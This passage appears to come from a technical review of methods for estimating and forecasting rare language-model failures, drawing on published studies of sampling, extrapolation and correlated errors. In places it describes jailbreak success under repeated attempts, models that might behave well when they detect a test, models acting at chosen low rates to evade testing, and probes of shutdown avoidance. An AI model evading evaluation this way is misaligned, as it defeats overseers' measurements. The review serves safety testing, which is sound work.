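Eshra and colleagues used subset simulation, an older engineering method that reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. They measured how often a model writes at least 20,000 tokens in reply to a short prompt, which wastes money and computing power. They also measured extreme repetition.

In one test, researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of its replies had at least 1,425 tokens. They kept the 100 prompts that produced those replies and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that brought the reply below 1,425 tokens. In the resulting set of 1,000, about 18% of replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a reply that long was therefore 10% × 18%, or 1.8%, after 1,900 tests. For rarer events, the method adds more intermediate thresholds. If one in ten replies passed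 each threshold, a one-in-a-billion event would take nine rounds and about 8,200 tests, provided every round worked as intended.

Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events, and nobody has yet shown that it would be accurate there.

The tests covered both behaviours in ten models with public weights, but only reply length in two commercial models. With prompts from the same distribution, the chance of a 20,000-token reply among the models with public weights ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. It was about 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting. When GPT-5.4 reached the 20,000-token limit, it had nearly always used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no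 visible answer.

#### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues adapted a method from molecular simulation to estimate the probability of failure. It starts many replies to the same prompt and gives them equal weights that add up to one. At several points, it groups the partial replies by how likely they seem to end in failure, then drops replies from crowded groups and copies replies in sparse ones so that each group continues with roughly the same number. If a group needs ten replies but has only one, with a weight of 0.001, the method splits it into ten copies with a weight of 0.0001 each. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failed replies at the end.

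The estimate is correct on average however the method groups the replies, but bad grouping makes it much less precise. In one test, Liu and colleagues estimated the chance that a small story-writing model would turn an innocent opening about a cabinet into a toxic story. The best version, which grouped early text by the model's internal activity and later text by a toxicity score, was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

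Liu and colleagues estimated the true rate at 1.24 in 100,000 from about a million direct samples. Those samples included only about 13 failures, so this reference figure has a relative error of nearly 30%. A method can come within 1% of it and still be much further from the true rate. Results also varied widely between runs, even for the best version.

They also tested the method on prompts that try to make Llama-3.1-8B give harmful answers. In three categories of harm, its average estimates were within 14% to 26% of those from direct sampling, while two competing methods were off by 31% to 129%. These failures were fairly common, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%.

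More distinctively, the samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes. Methods trained to find one kind of failure can miss replies that count as failures only under a broader definition. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, the competing methods underestimated the new rate by up to 61%. The Weighted Ensemble versions that used internal activity were within 3% of it, without new samples.

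### Failures that a search misses

In the importance sampling example, the tester spends 10,000 tests on inputs outside the risky 0.1%. If they all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for those inputs is 0.03%, which is 30 times the tester's estimate for the whole system. Suppose another 0.01% of inputs always fail. The true overall rate is then 11 in 100,000, but the tester has a 37% chance of missing this group and still reporting one in 100,000 with an error of 10%. A narrow margin of error is therefore trustworthy only if there is independent reason to think the search has found all the important failures.

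The cross-entropy method also can't improve its proposal until it has sampled a failure. Kim and colleagues leave the proposal unchanged after a round without one. If one problem in a billion produced a failure, ten rounds of 100,000 problems would have only a 0.1% chance of including one. Otherwise, the method would amount to direct sampling.

RareTrap can start without a serious failure because it works up from milder ones. This suits failures such as extremely long replies, since the search can start from replies that are only somewhat too long. It would help less with a model that reveals a password when it sees a certain phrase, because replies to similar phrases might show no sign of the problem. Wu and Hilton discuss a related worry, that a model might behave well whenever it detects a test and badly only after release. A search could then miss the failure even with the right questions,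 because the model might recognise the test from other clues.

Even a complete search measures the failure rate only for the inputs that the tester chose. RareTrap builds its prompts from 40 tokens in the vocabulary of a second model, and the prompts don't have to resemble anything a person would write. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with its safety filter. When Eshra and colleagues changed the second model, the results sometimes changed drastically. For one Nvidia model, the chance of a 20,000-token reply was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another. The researchers say these probabilities do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The figures are better suited to comparing models on the same prompts.

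The maths results have a similar limitation, because every value in a template was equally likely. If 2/7 is one of 20 fractions and accounts for 82% of failures, the failure rate would be about eight times as high with a textbook that used 2/7 ten times as often. Replaying real traffic avoids guessing such frequencies, but it is still direct sampling, so the rule of three applies.

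## Experiments in forecasting deployment failures from small evaluations

A test without failures can still contain near misses. Suppose two models each refuse all 1,000 harmful requests in an evaluation, but the first would comply with its worst request once in a thousand attempts and the second once in a billion. The rule of three gives both models the same 0.3% upper bound on the failure rate, although the first is much closer to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such near misses to forecast failures in sets of requests hundreds of times larger.

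Their method starts from each query's elicitation probability, its chance of producing the behaviour in question. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from it:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast is Q(n).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. If Q(n′) equals the threshold, the forecast is 1/n′.
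- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Behaviour frequency differs from the failure rate p. A model that fails one time in 100 on every query has a failure rate of 1%, but its behaviour frequency at a 50% threshold is zero.

### From ten near misses to a forecast

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the evaluation.
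2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each is. Among 1,000 queries, the highest counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 score, the second as one in 500, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability.

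On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of queries reach an elicitation probability of 10^−4 and the top 0.1% reach 10^−3. In natural logarithms, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. It is forecast to fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n.

| One query in | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
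| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 100%. Extending the tenfold rise in p itself would give 100% for the one-in-a-million query and an impossible 1,000% for the one-in-ten-million query. The same line also gives the behaviour frequency. About one query in 6.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%, and about one in 100 billion would exceed 50%.

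### Why the line might be straight

Extreme-value theory is the study of the largest of many independent draws, such as the highest flood in a century. One of its central theorems is that if the distribution of the rescaled maximum converges as the number of draws grows, the limit belongs to one of three families. Heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto lead to the Fréchet family, some distributions with an upper limit lead to the reverse Weibull, and many distributions in between lead to the Gumbel.

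For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding x is 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β). When x is large, ε is tiny and the chance is almost equal to ε, so the logarithm of this chance is approximately −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x.

The theorem doesn't show that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues argue for this by analogy with the training of language models, in which the average −log p of the correct text falls roughly as a power of the amount of compute used. Picking the most dangerous of n queries is also a crude form of optimisation, so the −log p of that query might fall as a power of n. The analogy is plausible, but the case for the method depends mainly on whether its forecasts are accurate.

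Belonging to the family isn't enough either, because the tail may become nearly straight only very far out. Normal distributions belong to it, but extending a line through the cutoffs for the top 1% and top 0.1% of a normal distribution puts the one-in-a-million value at 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, when the true figure is 4.8.

### Tests on Claude models

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, first tested requests for dangerous information, using 100,000 machine-written queries on each of 19 topics. For each query, they measured the probability that a model would give one fixed harmful answer. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so measuring this takes one run per query, whereas sampling might take thousands. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models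 were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, all now several generations old.

The log-normal model fitted for comparison assumes that all the scores follow a normal distribution. Its forecasts depend on the whole evaluation, including the many queries that are nowhere near failing. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

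| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but a minority were nearly worthless, and a developer would have trouble telling which kind they had because the method gives no margin of error.

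The straight-line forecast underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. Underestimates are the worse error if the forecast informs a decision about release, because they give false reassurance.

Increasing the evaluation size from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the straight line's typical error almost fivefold but barely changed the log-normal model's. For behaviour frequency, averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the error, measured in powers of ten. Much of that error therefore came from chance in which queries each evaluation included.

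A fixed answer is a narrow target, because a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies per query and counted any reply that contained a key piece of information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Simply assuming that deployment would bring nothing worse than the evaluation gave an error of about 3. This test is more realistic, but it can only work with failures common enough to appear in a few hundred samples. (Importance sampling could reach rarer ones, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to single queries.)

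In the tests of misaligned actions, which involved no attacker, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. One question was whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown for an update. Each question had one misaligned and one acceptable answer, and the elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

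The worst-query errors in this test look tiny, partly because a model choosing between two answers often gives each a sizeable probability. On questions where no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed the misaligned answer above 50%, the straight line's error rose from 0.06 to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal model. When Jones and colleagues combined answers across ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match what it does in open-ended work.

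### High aggregate risk without a dangerous query

Small elicitation probabilities add up over many queries just as small failure rates do. If each of 100,000 queries had an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, no query would look alarming in a test, but at least one failure would be almost certain.

Similarly, in the worked example, the forecast implies about 5.4 failures from the top 1% of a million queries, although even the worst query would probably fail only about one time in 20. Most of these failures come from the many queries with middling probabilities. If the developer blocked every query with an elicitation probability above 0.6%, about 4.3 of the 5.4 would remain.

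Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their misuse tests. The chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even though no single query routinely produced one. They simulated up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the 100,000 they had, so the longest simulations reused queries and slightly understated the risk.

### Power laws in repeated attempts

Unequal elicitation probabilities also determine what happens when someone repeats a query. If a query succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But in earlier experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, the share of harmful prompts still unanswered fell much more slowly, as a power of k.

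*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. Suppose prompts' elicitation probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a prompt with a probability of 50%, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about one in 1,000. Averaged over all prompts, the chance that k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% for ten attempts, 1% for 100 and 0.1% for 1,000. This average falls slowly because attempts on high-probability prompts soon succeed, and the prompts still without a success mostly have very low probabilities.

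More generally, if the density of elicitation probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share of prompts that survive k attempts falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, its converse. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the number of surviving prompts.

They checked the explanation on existing data from 159 harmful prompts. Success on each prompt followed the exponential rule, and for most models the average across prompts followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt worked on it within the attempts allowed, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the rise in average success.

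Schaeffer and colleagues also use this to forecast. They fit a distribution to the elicitation probabilities and calculate the average curve from it, rather than extending the curve directly. On artificial data, this cut the error in the estimated exponent b by about a factor of ten. Some of the same researchers later found, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), that this fit was biased towards low probabilities when there were few samples. They instead fit the raw counts of successes and attempts, and use more of the samples on the hardest prompts. They also warn against extending a line from the first few attempts, because an early trend may fade and leave a slower one.

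Both kinds of forecast use the distribution of elicitation probabilities, but they depend on opposite ends of it. Forecasts for repeated attempts on a fixed set of prompts depend on the prompts with the lowest probabilities, while forecasts for the worst of many different queries depend on the queries with the highest. A good fit at one end is therefore little evidence of a good fit at the other.

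### An independent test

The most detailed criticism so far is *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), by Schwarzer and Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They applied the straight-line forecast to 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how likely each of eleven open models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, was to begin a reply with an offensive word.

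With 44 prompts in the evaluation, the median forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the size where each forecast did worst, the actual worst-query risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

This is a harsh test, since 44 prompts is less than half the smallest evaluation that Jones and colleagues used, and the range describes each model's worst case. It also concerns only the first word of a reply. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 evaluation prompts to forecast results for 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four of five measures, including reply length and toxicity. For a measure very similar to the offensive-word one, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. These results make it hard to know in advance whether the method's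 forecasts will be too high or too low for real traffic.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. The first is chance variation in the ten highest scores. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average about a one-in-1,800 event. This error makes the line too steep and usually pushes the forecast up, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. The second is that the tail can bend away from the line beyond the evaluation. The forecast is too low if scores there rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off.

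The third source is a rare and dangerous kind of request that the evaluation happens to miss. A search for failures can miss it too. When scores on ordinary requests contain no information about the dangerous kind, no forecast based only on ordinary requests can predict it.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small evaluation and a large mock deployment, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, the fine-tuning cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer.

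Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempts on the WildChat prompts broke the models, which mostly replied with asterisks. A gentler version left a small model's ordinary replies largely intact and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They acknowledge the risk that a model trained to improve its score may learn to fail in ways the score doesn't measure, such as leaking the password later in the reply.

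### From three orders of magnitude to six

The longest forecasts that Jones and colleagues checked covered about three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to 90,000. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests would cover six. They suggest that this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but a small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line extends.

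In the worked example, some query should reach an elicitation probability of 10% after about 6.6 million queries. If the true value for the top 0.1% were 2 × 10^−3 instead of 10^−3, that would happen after about 330,000 queries. If it were 5 × 10^−4, it would take about 1.7 billion. In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the top 0.1% is a single query, so a twofold error would be unsurprising. Fitting ten points reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because all ten come from the top 1% of the evaluation.

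Jones and colleagues also drew the evaluation and the deployment from the same distribution. Real traffic changes, and a change too small to notice in ordinary statistics can determine the worst case. If two requests in every million came from a new source of dangerous queries, the old and new traffic would look almost identical, but a million requests would have an 86% chance of including at least one from that source. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the evaluation in the password game only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose about 4.5-fold.

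Forecasts from a fixed set of queries will probably understate what an attacker can achieve by rewriting a prompt after each refusal. Such an attacker breaks the assumption by Jones and colleagues that people don't adjust their queries to the model's replies, and the assumption by Kazdan and colleagues that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that some models can act at a chosen low rate, which would also undermine these forecasts if a model used this ability to misbehave too rarely to show up in tests.

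A partial remedy is to keep forecasting after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and refitting the line as requests arrive. After the first million requests, a forecast for a billion would extrapolate over three orders of magnitude instead of six, and the data would come from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) instead replays past traffic through a new model and checks the predicted failure rates against production.

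## Experiments on how far failures are shared across runs, models and versions

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common-cause failures with N-version programming, in which several people each write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each failed independently on one input in 1,000, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

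### Programs written separately

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the results against another program that had been through several million tests.

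Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.05% under independence. Some pairs overlapped far more than this average. For example, one program from California failed on all 323 inputs where one from Virginia failed.

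Some joint failures happened because students had made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but caused failures on the same inputs.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the failure rate from about 700 in a million to about 40, averaged over all possible groups of three. If the failures had been independent, it would have cut the rate to about one in a million.

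Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study at UCLA, programmers fixed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

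In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates. They also point out that counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics tested 20 programs for independence and also rejected it.

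The reply is convincing on whether failures are independent, but we can infer little about how much they would overlap elsewhere. Knight and Leveson used one small problem and acknowledge that the result may not extend to others. The question matters more in practice now that language models write code cheaply. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to generate many programs from one specification. If the same model writes them all, they may well share more faults than Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, each written by a different student.

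### Success on longer tasks

Failures can also depend on each other within a session. METR, a research organisation, describes an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, on which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each part of a task that would take a human one minute. If the time horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h).

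If the hazard rate is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. A constant rate would make sense if long tasks consist of many subtasks and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. Ord points out that it would also suggest agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. The fit is worse across AI models, since METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons.

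Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the chance of success is e^(−(t/s)^k). Here s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard stays constant during the task (k = 1), falls (k < 1) or rises (k > 1). Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), found this persuasive and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

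METR uses a log-logistic curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which fits slightly better than the Weibull. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, using k = 0.6 and β = 0.8.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 11 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 12 seconds | 3 seconds |
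| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

The curves differ by at most about a factor of two at 80% but by a factor of nearly 80 at 99.9%. METR had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. Time horizons are therefore almost no guide to failures that happen once in a thousand tasks, let alone once in a million.

### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Even a perfect fit with k below 1 wouldn't mean that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half 10%. An agent would complete about 27% of hour-long tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half. Applying the average failure rate for one-minute tasks, 5.5%, to every minute of every task would predict only about 3%. The hazard therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task.

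Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. He also suggested it as an explanation for the human results, which mix people of different abilities. Human success was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would leave only 0.4%. (Ord's own figure is 6.25%, but success would halve every hour and a half.)

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's can't rule out a hazard that rises during each task, so he uses repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty succeeds. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so the pair of runs is as risky as a single task of more than two hours. If it rises, the equivalent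 task is shorter than two hours.

Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. For the five models in the older dataset with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. Results from the newer dataset were less consistent. When Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed real people, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

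These results depend on assumptions that Zhao can't check, such as long tasks having the same mix of difficulty per minute as short ones. If long tasks are harder per minute, the hazard would seem to rise even if agents don't get worse as they work. The best test would vary the length of one task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer, with 10,664 runs on generated tasks of different lengths. A constant failure rate per step was the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success followed a threshold, and strong models were almost perfect up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. But the only alternatives tested were a straight line and a sudden threshold, so a slowly changing hazard could easily have looked constant.

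Zhao also cites an earlier finding that in 83% of cases in METR's repeated runs, a model either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on all of them, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Even restarting a failed task in a new session may therefore help less than the average success rate suggests.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so they only had to carry out the steps. The models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the context. Making the models larger didn't fix this by itself, but letting them reason before answering reduced it.

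Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each of 100 steps, and its first error raises that chance to 5% for the rest of the session. The chance of an error-free session is still 0.99^100, or 37%, because the error rate stays at 1% until the first error. But the average number of errors per session rises from 1 to about 2.5.

When multiplying per-step success rates to estimate how often a session is flawless, the correct error rate to use is the hazard rate, which is the chance of an error at a step given no earlier errors. In the example, the hazard rate stays at 1% until the first error, so 37% of sessions are flawless. Using the error rate averaged over all steps, about 2.5%, would give only 8%.

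Multiplication gives the chance that a session has no errors, but a session with errors may still succeed if the agent repairs them. If the agent in the example kept its 1% error rate but immediately repaired 80% of its errors, about 82% of sessions would end with every error corrected or none made. Such repairs raise the success rate in a study that counts only finished tasks, but not in a study of single steps.

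Sinha and colleagues also stress that small improvements in per-step accuracy let an agent complete much longer tasks. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.5% the number is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693.

### Copies of one model

If one agent is unreliable, an operator might run ten and combine their answers. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, using ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The agents took turns betting on questions with two possible answers. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

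The copies tended to get the same questions wrong. Outside the market, agents could not see each other's bets, and the correlation between two copies' errors averaged 0.68 across four model families. By the formula for effective sample size, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of copies would be equivalent to more than 1.5. In the market, increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 made no clear difference to accuracy.

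For models that are wrong 30% of the time, a correlation of 0.68 means that when one copy is wrong, another is wrong about 78% of the time. This is also a concern for testing, because the measured correlations are higher than the 0.5 used in the earlier example of repeated samples from one prompt.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage in which a model learns to favour answers that raters preferred. In their comparison of the same models before and after this stage, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. This is fairly strong evidence, because the earlier training stages were the same.

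Changing the agents' setup lowered the correlation somewhat. A higher temperature setting makes a model's choice of words more random. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%. Giving each agent a different role, such as sceptic or statistician, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Using different models was about as effective, with an average correlation of 0.40.

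The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which probably made the agents' errors more alike. The agents were also wrong about three times in ten, whereas a failure that happens once in a million requests might depend more on an unlucky choice of words, which copies wouldn't share, or on an unusual prompt, which would affect them all.

### Different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether different models make the same mistakes. It used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on HELM and 349 on Hugging Face's. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

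When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One pair of models, from Google and Writer, matched on 99.9% of their joint errors, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

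More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. This may be partly because accurate models miss only questions with a very plausible wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since two models that gave the right answer would both be marked wrong.

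These percentages apply only to questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure the chance that both fail. Two models that each fail once in 1,000 requests could agree on 60% of their joint errors whether they fail together almost never or as often as once in 1,000 requests.

Shared mistakes make models less reliable at grading each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A developer who measures failure rates with an automatic grader could therefore miss the failures that the grader would also produce.

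In another test, 20 simulated firms each picked a model at random to rank job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain all of the difference.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often two models fail together. They ran 38 models five times on each question in ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then subtracted the agreement expected from each model's error rate and from how often the other models gave each wrong answer. On the resulting scale, 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

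To predict this overlap without seeing any failures, they used a file-compression program to compare the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If two texts share patterns, the program can store them in less space together than separately. Models whose answers had less in common also shared fewer failures. The average overlap was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. When they compared the answers by meaning instead, the two averages were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139.

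The method could help an operator avoid a poor choice of backup, but it can't establish that two models fail independently. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. The rank correlation between dissimilarity and overlap was also only −0.22 after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, so many pairs will not fit the pattern.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a much higher figure for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated probabilities for 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already settled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise.

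That conclusion is too strong, because much of the correlation comes from how Spiro defines an error. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so an unpredictable outcome affects every forecaster's error in the same way. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses by each picking random numbers between 25% and 75%. Their forecasts are unrelated, but the correlation between their errors is about 0.92. The average forecasts are better evidence of a common bias, because all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

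### Successive versions

There is much less evidence about how errors carry over from one version of a model to the next. The study by Kim, Garg and colleagues includes two related Meta models, Llama 3.1 70B and the later Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which also handles images. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But this figure excludes questions that only one model got wrong, so it could be just as high even if the later model had fixed half of the earlier one's errors.

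None of the experiments described here follows a rare, severe failure from one version to the next, so they can't show how often such failures survive an update. The errors they measure are mostly wrong answers to test questions and unfinished tasks, which are common enough to count. A developer might fix a dangerous failure while leaving thousands of ordinary mistakes alone, or new training might bring back a failure that an earlier update had removed.

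A useful study would give the old and new versions of a model the same requests and count the errors that persist, disappear and newly appear, because the overall failure rate can stay the same even when many of the individual failures change. If each version fails on 1,000 of 100,000 requests, but only 700 of those requests are the same for both, the update has fixed 300 errors and introduced 300 new ones. A customer who had learned to work around the old errors would be worse off.

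A developer can check whether old failures persist with relatively few requests, by replaying recorded failures. With 100 of them, the estimate of the share that persists would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The developer should replay them on the old version too, because a prompt that fails only one time in 100 will probably succeed on the next attempt whether or not the update fixed anything. Finding new failures takes far more requests. By the rule of three, a developer would need three million fresh requests without a failure to bound the rate of new failures at one in a million.

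### A second model as a check

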